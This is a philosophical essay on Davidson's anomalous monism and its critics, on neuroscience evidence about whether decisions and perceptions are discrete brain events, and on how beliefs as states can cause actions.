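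The three premises seem to contradict one another. If a decision caused a movement, there must be a strict law about the two events, yet there are no strict laws about decisions. Davidson answers that events cause one another however we describe them, whereas laws apply to events only under particular descriptions. In the encyclopedia's example, a bomb destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the bridge to collapse, even though no engineer would look for a law about newsworthy events.

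Suppose that at half past ten the sister decided to ring her brother, and that this decision caused her hand to move towards the phone. The premise about cause and law implies that some strict law covers the decision and the movement. Anomalism implies that this law can't be about decisions as such. So the decision must also have another description that figures in a strict law. Davidson thought that only physics could be expected to provide a complete system of such laws, one that no outside influence could upset. The decision therefore has a physical description, which for Davidson makes it a physical event.

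Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because each mental event is also a physical event, and "anomalous" because mental events, described as mental, do not fall under strict laws. On this view, someone can know that her decision was a physical event without having any idea which one. He added that even a person who knew the whole physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event, described as mental.

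On Davidson's definitions, calling an event mental or physical tells us very little about its nature. An event is mental if some mental description picks it out. Davidson pointed out that the collision of two distant stars is therefore a mental event if it happened just as Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk, because we can describe it as the collision that was simultaneous with Jones's noticing. He accepted this result because extra mental events only make it harder to show that all mental events are physical.

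A description must be true of an event because of something about the event or its surroundings. In *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism*, Hemmo and Shenker ask whether descriptions capture a structure that was already there or create the kinds themselves. They argue that any worked-out answer commits Davidson either to a form of type identity or to a form of dualism about individual items. Davidson would probably refuse to look for such a structure, but he would still have no explanation of why one physical event is a decision and another, a few millimetres away, is not.

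### Why laws about belief could not be strict

Davidson's reason for anomalism is that we can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time. He imagines trying to say, without using any mental terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. We might propose that when he hears the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" he produces the sound "Yes". But this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, has heard a question and means to answer it. However many non-mental conditions we add, we always need a further mental one.

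The sister might say "Well, he's certainly reliable" when her brother fails to ring. Whether she believes it or is being sarcastic depends on what else she believes, wants and expects. We choose the interpretation that makes reasonable sense of her attitudes and actions together. Davidson allows that people can be irrational, but claims that we can recognise particular mistakes only against a background of mostly true and consistent beliefs. If we found no intelligible pattern at all, we would stop treating her as someone with beliefs.

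He compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we might decide that the rods had bent or that the method was faulty, but we would not report that length works differently with these rods. The rule is part of what makes something a measurement of length. Davidson thinks that standards of rationality are similarly part of what makes something a description of belief or desire, while nothing in physics has to meet those standards.

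Suppose there were a strict law that anyone whose brain is in condition B believes her brother is honest. The sister's brain is in condition B, but over the next month she hides her purse, checks everything he tells her and warns her friends about him. Under the law, we would still have to say that she believes he is honest, even though her behavior makes more sense if she doesn't. Davidson concludes that, as long as we think of people as rational, we can't both accept such a law and attribute beliefs according to what makes sense of a person.

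The argument supports a weaker conclusion than Davidson wanted. A dispute of this kind would arise only if brain conditions and rational patterns indicated different attitudes. *Anomalous Monism*, an Oxford handbook entry, reports that several critics have responded to Kim's reconstruction of the argument by saying that, for all we know, laws about the brain might reliably assign people attitudes that fit together rationally. It would be surprising if they did, but Davidson hasn't shown that it is impossible. He admitted that nothing he could say about the matter deserved to be called a proof.

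Davidson also accepted that there are rough generalizations. Wanting something badly and failing to get it usually leads to disappointment, and a certain sort of brain event may usually accompany a certain sort of thought. He thought such regularities are useful and give us reason to believe that one event caused another. But he thought we can't make them exact by adding more conditions of the same sort, because outside events can always interfere, as when a blow to the head stops a person from drawing an obvious conclusion.

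The argument also doesn't fit every mental event equally well, because it is about attitudes with content, which can support or contradict one another. A pang that is just a sensation can do neither, so the demand for rationality gives no reason to think strict laws about pangs are impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore takes anomalous monism to concern propositional attitudes and not pains or tickles. If someone found a strict law linking pangs with discharges, Davidson's argument could not show that pangs are physical events, and one would have to argue for that as Place, Smart or Lewis did.

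### The weakest step

Few people deny that decisions sometimes cause movements, and there is at least a serious case for anomalism. The claim that every cause and effect fall under a strict law has the least support. We are often certain that striking a particular match lit it, although we know that not all struck matches light. Davidson can reply that a strict law covers the two events under some other description, in terms of molecules and heat. But this shows only that such a law could exist in each case.

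In *Mental Events*, Davidson assumed the principle that causes and effects fall under strict laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews his later attempts to defend it. One starts from the idea that only some of our words pick out real changes. Doctors once explained diseases by changes in the bodily humours, and we now think that no such changes took place, because there are no genuine laws about humours. Davidson inferred that causation requires real change and that real change requires a law. The encyclopedia objects that a law with exceptions would be enough to distinguish real changes from imaginary ones, and it raises the same objection to his other arguments for the principle.

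This gap matters because Davidson allows rough laws about the mind. If a rough law is enough for causation, then "people who decide to ring someone usually reach for the phone" could be the law that covers the sister's decision and the movement of her hand. We would then have no reason to think the decision also needs a physical description, and the argument could not continue.

Even if strict laws are necessary, Davidson still has to show that they are all physical. He relies on the idea that physics is complete in a way that no other science is, so that physical events never need a non-physical cause. Lewis's argument for type identity has a similar premise. A dualist who thinks that decisions affect the brain in ways physics can't account for will reject both premises.

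Late in his life Davidson also weakened the conclusion. In 1970 he held that a physical description could pick out each mental event uniquely. By 1999, the encyclopedia reports, he thought that a strict law covering a person's decision would concern the distribution of forces and matter throughout a region much larger than that person. He then claimed only that *some* physical description applies to each mental event, which is a very weak claim. "It happened in the Milky Way" is a physical description of a sort, and it applies to the sister's decision whether or not the decision was an event in her brain.

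### Rational and physical explanation

Some critics accept that mental events have physical causes and effects but deny that they are physical events. In *Levels of Explanation and the Individuation of Events*, Brewer (1998) argues that when we explain people's actions by their reasons, we pick out different events from those we pick out in physics.

He starts from cases in which a reason causes something in the wrong way. In one, taken from Kathleen Lennon, a hypnotist arranges that the next belief Jane forms, whatever it is, will make her believe that there are six apples on the table. The hypnotist then gets her to believe that there are two groups of three apples, and she comes to believe that there are six. Her belief about the two groups caused her belief about the six, and it was also an excellent reason for it. But it isn't *why* she believes that there are six, in the sense we want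 when we ask for her reasons, because any other new belief, such as one about the weather, would have had the same effect.

Brewer concludes that in a real explanation by reasons, the cause must have its effect *because* it is a reason for that effect. He thinks this requirement comes from what beliefs and desires are. People who believe things are trying to get the world right, and this commits them to believing what follows from what they already believe. Physical explanation requires only that events of one sort tend to lead to events of another.

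Brewer then compares events with statues. If someone melts down a bronze statue to make a support for a bridge, the bronze still exists but the statue doesn't. The philosopher David Wiggins infers that the statue and the bronze were never one thing, because different conditions govern how long each lasts. Brewer doubts this treatment of material objects but thinks something like it is right for events. What counts as one event, with a beginning and an end, depends partly on the kind of explanation we are giving. A decision is a unit when we are explaining someone's conduct, but in physical terms the same stretch of activity may look like an arbitrary selection from everything going on.

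He doesn't mean that explaining things in this way creates decisions. He borrows Wiggins's comparison with fishing, in which the size of the net determines which fish we catch, but not which fish there are. He also doesn't need an immaterial soul for decisions to take place in, just as Wiggins doesn't need immaterial stuff for statues to be made of. Mental events would depend on physical events but would not be identical to any of them.

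A defender of Davidson can accept the hypnotist case and deny that it has anything to do with identity. The two beliefs lack the right connection, but each could still have begun with a physical event. We also give quite different kinds of explanation for a single event without concluding that there were two. In Davidson's example, a catastrophe in a village turns out to have been an avalanche. A historian may explain the catastrophe by the mayor's decision to build on the slope, while a physicist explains the avalanche by fresh snow that didn't bind to the old.

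Brewer answers a reply of this sort by arguing that if physics fully described the causal relations in a single network of events, nothing in that network would distinguish a cause that works by being a reason from one that merely happens to be a reason. This is a real difficulty, but it concerns which features of an event matter to its effects. A brick may break a window because it is heavy and not because it is red, and there is still only one impact. The familiar objection that mental properties make no causal difference in Davidson's theory arises here, and it would remain even if every mental event were physical.

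The comparison with statues is also less helpful than it looks. We know that the bronze can outlast the statue because we have seen metal melted down. To draw the same conclusion about decisions, we would need a case in which the physical activity started before the decision or continued after it, and no part of that activity began and ended with the decision. Brewer gives reasons to expect such mismatches but doesn't describe one.

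### Which physical event was it?

The British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby had already asked which physical events the mental ones could be. Suppose the sister takes a few seconds to work out that her brother has forgotten to ring. She looks at the clock, remembers that he finishes work at six, and draws the conclusion. Billions of nerve cells are active during those seconds. We could identify her reasoning with the firing of one group of cells, with the firing of a slightly larger group, or with the first group's firing together with the chemical changes that led up to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the objection that it would be arbitrary to choose one of these as the reasoning and call the others its immediate causes or effects. Our ordinary talk about reasoning is far too imprecise to decide between them.

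Treating a mental event as a sum of small physical events doesn't obviously make it a physical event. Perhaps a piece of reasoning is the sum of many neural discharges, as a battle is the sum of many shots and movements, but we would have to know which discharges to include. Brewer, drawing on Hornsby, doubts that everything happening in the body at the time divides into what is part of the mental event and what isn't. He adds that any such division must rest on the person's reasons rather than on physics, and so, in his view, the resulting sum wouldn't be a physical event.

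This last point seems to depend on what "physical event" means. If an event is physical only when physicists would have their own reasons to treat it as a unit, Brewer is right, but then many battles and traffic jams aren't physical events either. If an event is physical whenever it consists entirely of smaller physical events, then a sum of such events still counts even if only a psychologist would care about it. Davidson's definition is at least as broad, since it requires only a physical description, such as a very long list of discharges.

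Defenders can also reply to the charge of arbitrariness. Davidson argued from general premises that each mental event has some physical description, so he doesn't have to identify that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that we should not confuse whether a thought was a physical event with whether we can find out which one. This reply is only as strong as Davidson's argument, so someone who doubts that all causes fall under strict laws will want to hear more about which physical events are the candidates.

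A better reply compares events with mountains. No rule determines exactly where a mountain ends, but Davidson points out that we locate it well enough by its summit. We locate explosions approximately too, and he quotes an article on detecting underground tests that gives the site of an explosion to within about eight kilometres. Countless slightly different masses of rock could be the mountain, and nothing makes one of them the right choice. But they are all masses of rock, so the uncertainty is no reason to think the mountain is anything else. Likewise, if every reasonable candidate for the sister's reasoning is some physical activity in her brain, our inability to choose between them doesn't count against the claim that her reasoning was physical.

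This works only if one of the candidates is identical to the reasoning. A critic who thinks that reasoning consists of physical events, as a statue consists of bronze, can give the same account of the blurred edges. Hornsby's question therefore makes it harder to see what evidence would favour token identity over this weaker relation, though it doesn't refute token identity. A scientist who knew every discharge in the sister's brain, and everything about her reasons, might find no observation that would decide between identity and constitution.

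The Oxford handbook's entry mentions a related objection, that mental events depend on one another too closely to be separate items. The sister's decision at half past ten, for example, depends on her beliefs about her brother, the phone and the time. But an event can be distinct even if its description depends on other events, as with Mole's winning goal.

### From events to beliefs

If Davidson's argument succeeds, the sister's decision to ring was a physical event, and so was her concluding that her brother had forgotten. It doesn't follow that her ten-year belief in his honesty was anything physical. Davidson says in *Mental Events* that his theory does not cover processes, states and attributes, if these differ from individual events. In his example of perception, the approaching ship causes a man to *come to* believe something, which is a change that happens at a particular time.

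A state need not be physical just because a physical event started it. A wedding, for example, consists of physical acts such as saying words and signing a register. But being married is not a condition of the couple's bodies, and a complete examination of both of them would not reveal it. So even if the sister came to trust her brother through a physical event, we still need to explain what her trust consists in afterwards.

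Davidson does make one claim that covers states, which is that an object can't change in any mental respect without changing in some physical respect. He calls this relation "supervenience". If he is right, the sister couldn't have stopped trusting her brother while everything physical about her stayed the same. But supervenience is a form of dependence, not identity, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Davidson never argued for supervenience. It also seems to conflict with anomalism. If two people who are alike in every physical respect must be alike mentally, then "anyone in exactly this physical condition trusts her brother" looks like a law without exceptions. Davidson's best answer may be one he once suggested, that the dependence holds only when other things are equal.

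A philosopher who wants to extend token identity to beliefs needs a further argument. She could argue that coming to believe something leaves the brain in a new condition, and that believing it is being in that condition. This is a claim about general states, so it needs the same kind of evidence as type identity. Or she could claim that the woman's individual state of belief is an individual state of the woman's brain, but then she has to answer Marcus's arguments against token states.

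## Do decisions and experiences occur in the brain as discrete events?

The sister's decision to ring her brother is more plausibly a physical event than her ten years of trusting him, because it happened at a particular time. If it was a physical event, a good enough recording of her brain should show something that began and ended at about half past ten. Decisions like hers are too complicated to follow cell by cell, but since the 1990s neuroscientists have recorded nerve cells in monkeys making a much simpler decision.

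### Deciding which way the dots move

The monkey looks at the centre of a screen while a cloud of dots flickers there. Some dots move together, say left or right, and the rest jump at random. The monkey gets juice for moving its eyes to the target on the side the dots are moving towards. The experimenters make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together, which they call the coherence. At zero coherence there is no correct side, but the monkey still chooses one.

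Many of the recordings come from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a small region of the parietal cortex. Some cells there become active when the monkey is about to look at a particular part of the screen. Such a cell's average firing rate over many trials climbs before the monkey chooses the target there, and climbs faster when the coherence is higher.

The usual explanation is that the monkey adds up evidence until it has enough. In the "drift-diffusion" model, x is the running total in favour of left:

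x(t + Δt) = x(t) + kCΔt + noise

C is the coherence, counted as negative if the dots move right, and k is a constant for how much evidence the monkey gets from the motion. The drift, kC, pushes the total steadily, while noise makes it wander, or diffuse. A second total tracks the evidence for right in the same way, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the choice. This explains why hard decisions are slower and more often wrong.

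But a cell's average firing rate across trials can climb gradually even if the rate jumps abruptly on every trial. Suppose a cell jumps from 20 spikes a second to 40 on each of five trials, at 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 milliseconds. The average goes from 20 to 24, 28, 32, 36 and 40. With hundreds of trials the average would look like a smooth ramp, although the cell never fired at a rate between 20 and 40.

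Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, tested this possibility on recordings of 40 LIP cells in macaques, all of which ramped on average. They fitted two models to each cell's spike times. In one, the firing rate drifts noisily until it reaches an upper limit. In the other, it stays at a neutral level and then jumps once, up or down, at a time that varies between trials. The stepping model fitted better for 31 of the 40 cells. The steps it identified also predicted the monkeys' choices better than spike counts did, although the researchers had not used the choices to fit the model.

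In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that the comparison was unfair to the ramping model. The monkey saw the dots for between half a second and a second but did no better with more time, so it had probably used only part of each showing. If the monkey started adding up evidence at different times on different trials, the stepping model could fit this, since its jumps can come at any time, but the ramping model had a fixed starting time. They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each counting for or against a choice. The LIP cells changed their firing a little with every shape instead of jumping once to a final level.

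In *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that stepping gave a better statistical description of most of the cells. That is a much weaker claim than that monkeys decide in a single jump. The 2015 paper had pointed out that if different cells jump at different moments on the same trial, their combined activity could still rise gradually. It had also allowed that LIP cells might merely register a decision made elsewhere in the brain.

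A later reanalysis, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski, 2019), used more flexible models. Once the ramping model allowed for a cell's baseline firing and for a rate that levels off, it accounted for about as many cells as the stepping model. But many of the fitted ramps were so noisy that they were not very different from steps. In simulations in the supplement to *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain*, an unreviewed preprint, the statistical method identified true steps reliably but identified true ramps less often as they became noisier. So there may be no clear answer to whether a single cell steps or ramps.

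### Watching many cells at once

Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the problem to working out how a flock of birds turns. Watching many birds during a single turn may make this clear, whereas watching one bird through many turns may never do so.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from between 54 and 203 cells at a time in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of two monkeys, which could respond as soon as they were ready. At each moment, the researchers combined the cells' activity into a single weighted sum. Several ways of choosing the weights gave similar curves for a given trial.

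On individual trials these curves wandered up and down rather than climbing steadily or making one clean jump. Curves from trials with equally strong motion also spread further apart as time passed, roughly as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

When the curve wandered higher on one of two trials with equally weak motion, the monkey was more likely to choose the target on that side, and to choose it sooner. The researchers checked this on trials where the response came at least 670 milliseconds after the dots appeared. A measurement at 550 milliseconds contained much of the information about the choice that earlier measurements had provided. We would expect this of a running total, because it includes everything added earlier.

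This is good evidence that the combined activity builds up gradually and irregularly during a single decision. It doesn't rule out jumps in individual cells, because each curve adds up the activity of many cells. But the combined activity matters more to whether decisions are discrete events, because if the sister's decision was something in her brain, it probably involved a great many cells.

### Which part of this was the decision?

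Suppose that something similar happens when a person makes up her mind. Her decision still shouldn't be identified with the whole build-up, from the first evidence to the threshold, because the build-up corresponds to deliberating. If the dots disappeared halfway through, there would have been some build-up even though the monkey hadn't decided anything.

Reaching the threshold is a better match for an achievement such as deciding, but it may not be a distinct physical event. When a river reaches the top of its bank, nothing special has to happen in the water at that moment. The level matters because the fields then flood. Similarly, a certain level of activity in the monkey's LIP may count as the threshold only because of its effects elsewhere in the brain. Steinemann and colleagues describe a companion study in which the accumulation ended with a burst of activity in the superior colliculus,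 a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements.

The threshold also need not be constant. In the model that Steinemann and colleagues fitted to the monkeys' behaviour, it falls over time, so a total too low to end the deliberation early on may be enough later. They point out that a growing "urgency" signal, which pushes the activity up however weak the evidence is, has an equivalent effect. The two descriptions can therefore give the same decision time, even though the threshold falls in one and the urgency signal raises the activity towards it in the other.

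It is also hard to say exactly when the threshold was reached. In the model, an average of 317 milliseconds of one monkey's response time is spent on things other than deciding. About 200 milliseconds pass before the evidence starts to accumulate, and the rest pass between the decision and the eye movement. People, unlike monkeys, can say when something happened to them, for example by reporting where a moving clock hand was at the time, but their reports aren't exact either. *Decoding time from space* (2026), a review of this method, describes an effect in which people place their own action slightly too late and its result slightly too early.

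A decision may not be a single event that can be assigned a time. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, a preprint from September, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to judge which way dots were moving, and to report that they had decided before reporting their answer. The monkey first looked at a blue target, which made the dots disappear but gave no answer. After some further eye movements, it looked at one of two red targets to report the direction.

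The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP cells over 31 sessions. The cells that predicted when the monkey would stop watching were mostly different from those that predicted its answer. Only about 5 per cent of the cells that contributed most to either prediction were among the strongest contributors to both. But from 200 to 300 milliseconds after the dots appeared, chance variations in the activity related to the answer increasingly predicted later variations in the activity related to stopping.

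The monkey may have gone through one process of deciding, as the researchers believe, but different cells were involved in ending that process and in choosing "left". In most decisions these go together, and we use one word for both. If a philosopher asks which activity was identical with the decision, we may first have to ask whether she means the end of the process or the choice of "left".

A decision can also move from one group of cells to another. So and Shadlen (2022), in *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, recorded from two monkeys that had to move their eyes while they were still deciding. The cells that were active before the movement passed the information on to cells that became active after it. A decision therefore shouldn't be identified with the activity of one fixed set of cells. It can still be a physical event, just as a storm that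 crosses from France into Germany is still one storm, even though it ends up in different air.

Perhaps neither the build-up nor the crossing is the decision. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* (2017) suggests that much of the build-up comes from preparing to move the eyes. So and colleagues accept that the build-up and this preparation are closely related, but they favour the view that a decision of this kind is a developing commitment to an action, such as looking left.

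That view is plausible for a monkey that can answer only by moving its eyes. It would also fit the sister's decision to ring, since that was a decision to act. It is less plausible for her conclusion that her brother had forgotten, which she could have reached without being about to make any particular movement. Huk and Meister (2012), in *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, question more broadly whether such well-controlled laboratory tasks accurately show how the brain gets from sensing to acting.

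The end of the accumulation is still the best candidate for when the monkey decided. A defender of token identity could take the decision to be a brief stretch of activity around that time, in LIP, the colliculus and any other areas where it turns out to matter. Its boundaries would be blurred, like a mountain's, and we can't tell from the recordings whether this activity is the decision or only constitutes it.

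### Does conscious perception come in moments?

We expect a decision to end, whereas seeing seems to go on without a break while our eyes are open. Some people have thought that seeing is really a series of separate moments, an idea that *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* (2020) traces to Buddhist writers of the fourth century. The same article quotes the neuroscientists Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch, who surveyed the modern evidence and were surprised that nobody had settled such a basic question.

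In the simplest version, the brain takes snapshots at regular intervals. Researchers have linked these intervals to rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. For example, some studies suggest that attention samples the world seven or eight times a second, or once every 125 to 143 milliseconds.

The idea that experience comes in regular snapshots has several problems. We would miss anything that happened between two snapshots, and no experiment has found one sampling rate that holds across different tasks. *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* (2021) adds that a fast-moving object should leave a smear in each snapshot, as in a long-exposure photograph, yet we usually see moving objects sharply.

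In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) proposed a two-stage theory that avoids these problems. First, the brain unconsciously analyses what reaches the eyes, almost continuously and in fine temporal detail. When this analysis is complete, after up to several hundred milliseconds, the result becomes conscious all at once. Nothing is lost between conscious moments, because the unconscious stage never stops.

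The main evidence comes from cases in which a later stimulus changes how people see or feel an earlier one. If an experimenter flashes a disk in one place and then, after a short blank, in another, people see a single disk moving across the gap. They can't have seen it start to move before the second flash, because until then nothing showed whether or where it would move. In the "rabbit" illusion, several quick taps at the wrist followed by taps near the elbow feel like something hopping up the arm. The later taps seem to change where people feel the earlier ones. *Time consciousness* (2021) quotes supporters of another theory of consciousness who say that a stimulus can change how people perceive one that came several hundred milliseconds earlier.

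Estimates of how long each moment takes vary a good deal. *Consciousness Without Content* (2020) reports figures of 100 to 500 milliseconds for the unconscious stage. *From the origins to the stream of consciousness and its neural correlates* (2022) allows 100 to 450 milliseconds between one conscious state and the next, a range chosen to be wide enough to cover very different experiments. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *Consciousness Without Content* warns that people sometimes confuse how long a stimulus must last for us to notice it with how long the experience lasts. A camera may need only a hundredth of a second of light to take a picture, but the picture can last much longer.

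### The case for continuous perception

Critics reply that perception can be delayed and still be continuous. Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) report in *Building perception block by block* that Fekete and colleagues suggested that what we see at each moment depends on a "sliding window" covering the recent past. When two flashes are both inside the window, we see motion. Similarly, a rolling average of temperature reflects the last few days but can be updated at any moment.

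Doerig and colleagues object that as the window slides, it should at first contain only the first disk, then both, then only the second. People should therefore see a still disk, a moving disk and another still disk, but they see only the moving one. This is a good objection to a simple window that turns whatever it contains into an experience, but it is less effective against a continuous process that can hold back or correct earlier results. A person also describes what she saw only after the second flash. She may have seen a still disk for a moment and lost all trace of it once she saw the motion, in which case her report would be the same as if she had never seen it.

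Such illusions generally show only that the brain combines information over time before we can report what we saw, which both sides accept. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes a critic, White, who doubts whether it is clear what evidence would show that perception comes in separate frames. To support the discrete view, researchers would need evidence that distinguishes an experience that arrives all at once from one that develops gradually but can be reported only at the end.

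Fekete and colleagues also argued that if what we experience changes, something in the brain must change too, because otherwise consciousness would not depend on physical processes. Doerig and colleagues agree that different experiences need different brain states, but deny that an experience *of* change needs a *changing* brain state. A single state could represent the disk's whole journey, just as the word "fast" represents speed without moving. Similarly, the brain could represent a flash as lasting 40 milliseconds without taking 40 milliseconds.

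If they are right, we can infer little about how long anything in the brain lasted from how long an experience seems to last. A twinge that seems to take half a second could become conscious all at once, with "half a second" as part of its content. O'Shaughnessy would probably object that this leaves out the experience itself, since he thinks experience is always in flux. Doerig and colleagues accept that there is a conflict. They hold that the experience of motion only *seems* to extend over time, and they describe their position as close to illusionism, the view that the felt qualities of experience do not exist as separate things but only seem to. Someone who rejects illusionism can accept all their experimental results and still think that her experience lasted as long as it seemed to.

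### Smooth processes and countable events

Individual decisions and glimpses could still be countable even if neuroscientists proved that deciding and perceiving are completely smooth processes in the brain. The Earth turns at a nearly constant speed, yet the sun rises once each morning. We time a sunrise by when the sun's edge appears over the horizon, and neither the Earth nor the sun has to change abruptly at that moment. Similarly, the monkey's running total could drift continuously up to its threshold, and the monkey would still have made one decision.

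Jumps on a small scale also do not divide a larger event into separate events. A two-minute kiss in a film shown at 24 frames a second takes up 2,880 frames, but it is one kiss. If every cell in LIP turned out to step, it would not follow that the monkey made one decision per step. If perception came in moments of a fifth of a second, a ten-second pang would take up about fifty of them and could still be one pang.

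How we divide time also depends partly on us. *Event as the central construal of psychological time in humans* (2024) argues that people think of time as discrete events more readily than as hours or years, although the world changes continuously. So a sharp boundary in our language may not match one in the brain. That doesn't make the events imaginary, since the sun would rise even if nobody divided time into days.

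Recordings can still rule out particular candidates. If the LIP signal had been unrelated to when the monkey responded and which target it chose, researchers would have had no reason to connect it with the decision. And if they could change that signal during the build-up without affecting the choice, they would have to look for the decision elsewhere.

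## If a belief is not an event, how can it cause an action?

Suppose a man takes his umbrella because he believes it will rain. A belief is a state, but many philosophers hold that only events are causes. If they are right, either his belief was an event or it didn't cause him to take the umbrella. The same puzzle arises for things without minds. If someone knocks a vase off a shelf and it breaks, we may say it broke because it was fragile, and fragility isn't an event either.

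### Why reasons had to be causes

In the early 1960s, many philosophers would have denied that the man's belief caused anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the view common at the time, this sentence explains why Gilbert knelt without identifying a cause. We understand the kneeling once we see it as part of a proposal, as we understand an odd chess move once we see the plan behind it.

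Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this view, in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He agreed that giving a person's reason fits the action into an intelligible pattern, but he thought this left something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a man who moves his hand and who wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave to someone. Each desire would make sense of the movement, but he may have acted on only one. Davidson argued that the reason he acted on is the one that caused him to act. People can be wrong about which reason they acted on. In one of Davidson's examples, someone poisons Charles, believing he is doing it to save Charles pain, when his real motive is to get Charles out of the way.

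If reasons are causes, it matters what sort of thing a cause can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, a popular view is that individual causes and effects are events, though some philosophers prefer facts, conditions or the values of variables. One advantage of events is that they happen at definite times, so we can say that one came first and led to another. Anyone who accepts both Davidson's argument and the view that causes are events has a motive to look for something event-like about belief.

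### When a state begins

Davidson considered the objection that beliefs and desires can't be causes because they are states. He first replied that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a plate broke because it had a crack, or that a plane crashed on take-off because the air was abnormally hot. But he admitted that this doesn't fully meet the objection. The plate may have had its crack for weeks, so something else must have happened to make it break when it did. He held that citing a standing condition like the crack gives us a cause only if we assume that an event also preceded the break.

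He then suggested that the event might be the beginning of the state, which he called its "onslaught". The beginning is an event even though the state is not. Someone may start wanting a melon when they see one, and a belief may begin when a person notices, learns or remembers something. This fits the case of the man with the umbrella well, since he saw the clouds at eight o'clock, came to believe that it would rain, and reached for the stand a few seconds later.

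It works much less well for the sister, who had trusted her brother for ten years when a colleague asked about the office keys. Suppose she handed them over because she trusted him, and her trust began the day he owned up to something. His owning up and her coming to trust him were both events, but both would still have happened if she had lost her trust in him last year, and then she would have kept the keys. So the explanation has to mention that she *still* trusted him, which is not an event. If her trust grew so slowly that it had no definite beginning, there may not even have been an onset to mention.

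An event can have effects long afterwards. When someone lights a long fuse, its burning is a series of events that connects the match with the explosion. Between the brother's confession and the question about the keys, the sister simply went on trusting him. A great deal happened in her brain during those years, but we would need a reason to think that some series of those events was her continuing to trust him.

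Davidson had a better answer for cases like hers. The philosopher A. I. Melden had challenged anyone who thinks actions have mental causes to say which event makes a driver raise his arm to signal. Davidson replied that at some moment the driver noticed his turn coming up. The driver's wish to arrive safely was one of the more or less fixed purposes that guide a whole journey, not an event. In the same way, the sister's trust was already there when she heard the colleague's question, and hearing it was the event that led her to hand over the keys.

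This explains the timing of the action but leaves the belief's role unclear. A woman who distrusted her brother would have heard the same question and refused to hand over the keys. Trust therefore made the difference, although it wasn't the event that caused the action. Davidson compared cases in which we can't name the event to a bridge collapsing because of a structural defect. We are sure that some event set off the collapse, even if we don't know which, but that doesn't explain what the defect contributed.

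Perhaps the vase's fragility explains very little about why it broke. Davidson noted that if something is water-soluble, it follows that it dissolves when put in water, so citing its solubility is less informative than citing its crystal structure. Even so, "it broke because it was fragile" isn't empty, because a hard enough knock will break a sturdy vase too. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires explain more than solubility does, since no single test defines them. A desire, for example, also shows in a person's feelings and in actions that it gives no reason for.

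### Facts that matter

Steward (2011), in *Perception and the Ontology of Causation*, thinks it is a mistake to look for an event, or anything like one, behind every causal explanation. She rejects the network model, on which causal history is a web of individual items linked by the relation of causing. Her simplest counterexample is "The match did not light because it was not struck". This seems as causal as "The match lit because it was struck", but if it is true, there was no striking and no lighting, so there are no events for the relation to connect. Inventing an event of not-striking would be the same mistake as inferring from "no one came to my lecture" that somebody called No One was there.

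Beliefs often explain why people don't do things. The sister believed her brother, so she did not check his story about the car. This is an ordinary explanation by belief, even though there was no event of not-checking for an inner item to produce.

Steward next considers states, using the example of a match that lit because it was dry, when most of the others in the box were damp. Dryness isn't an event, so a defender of the network might say that the cause was an individual item, this match's dryness this morning. Steward replies that if this item has many properties, as a real particular does, then saying it caused the lighting doesn't guarantee that it did so because it was a case of *dryness*. If that is its only property, it is hard to distinguish from the fact that the match was dry, which is where the explanation started.

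Steward therefore separates three kinds of things we call causes. Objects and people act on other things, events make other events happen, and facts matter to whether something happens. When the vase broke, a careless visitor knocked it, the knock made it break, and the fact that it was fragile mattered. A fact isn't a part of the world that could push anything. For Steward, the match's dryness mattered because of a general relationship between quantities: the damper a match head is, the more of the heat from striking it goes into evaporating water, and the less is left to light it. The transaction is between the match head and the sandpaper, and we don't have to add another in which the dryness does something.

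The umbrella example fits this account quite well. The man moved his arm, and seeing the clouds may have been the event that prompted the movement. The fact that he believed it would rain mattered because people who think rain is likely generally put up with carrying an umbrella, while others leave it at home. None of this requires his belief to have begun recently, so Steward can say the same about the sister's ten-year-old trust.

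Steward admits she has no worked-out theory of what makes all these relationships causal. She suggests it may have to do with manipulation, the idea that we can alter one thing by altering another. If someone tells the man at the door that the forecast has changed, he puts the umbrella back. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't yet explain what the news altered about him.

### Causing and explaining

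A defender of the network can accept most of this and deny that "because" always reports causation. Beebee (2004) takes this line in *Causing and Nothingness*, using Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. We can give such information without naming a cause. When we say that President Kennedy died because somebody shot him, the cause is the shot a particular person fired. There was no second, vaguer event of somebody-or-other's shooting him. We learn from the explanation only that the causal history of his death included a shooting.

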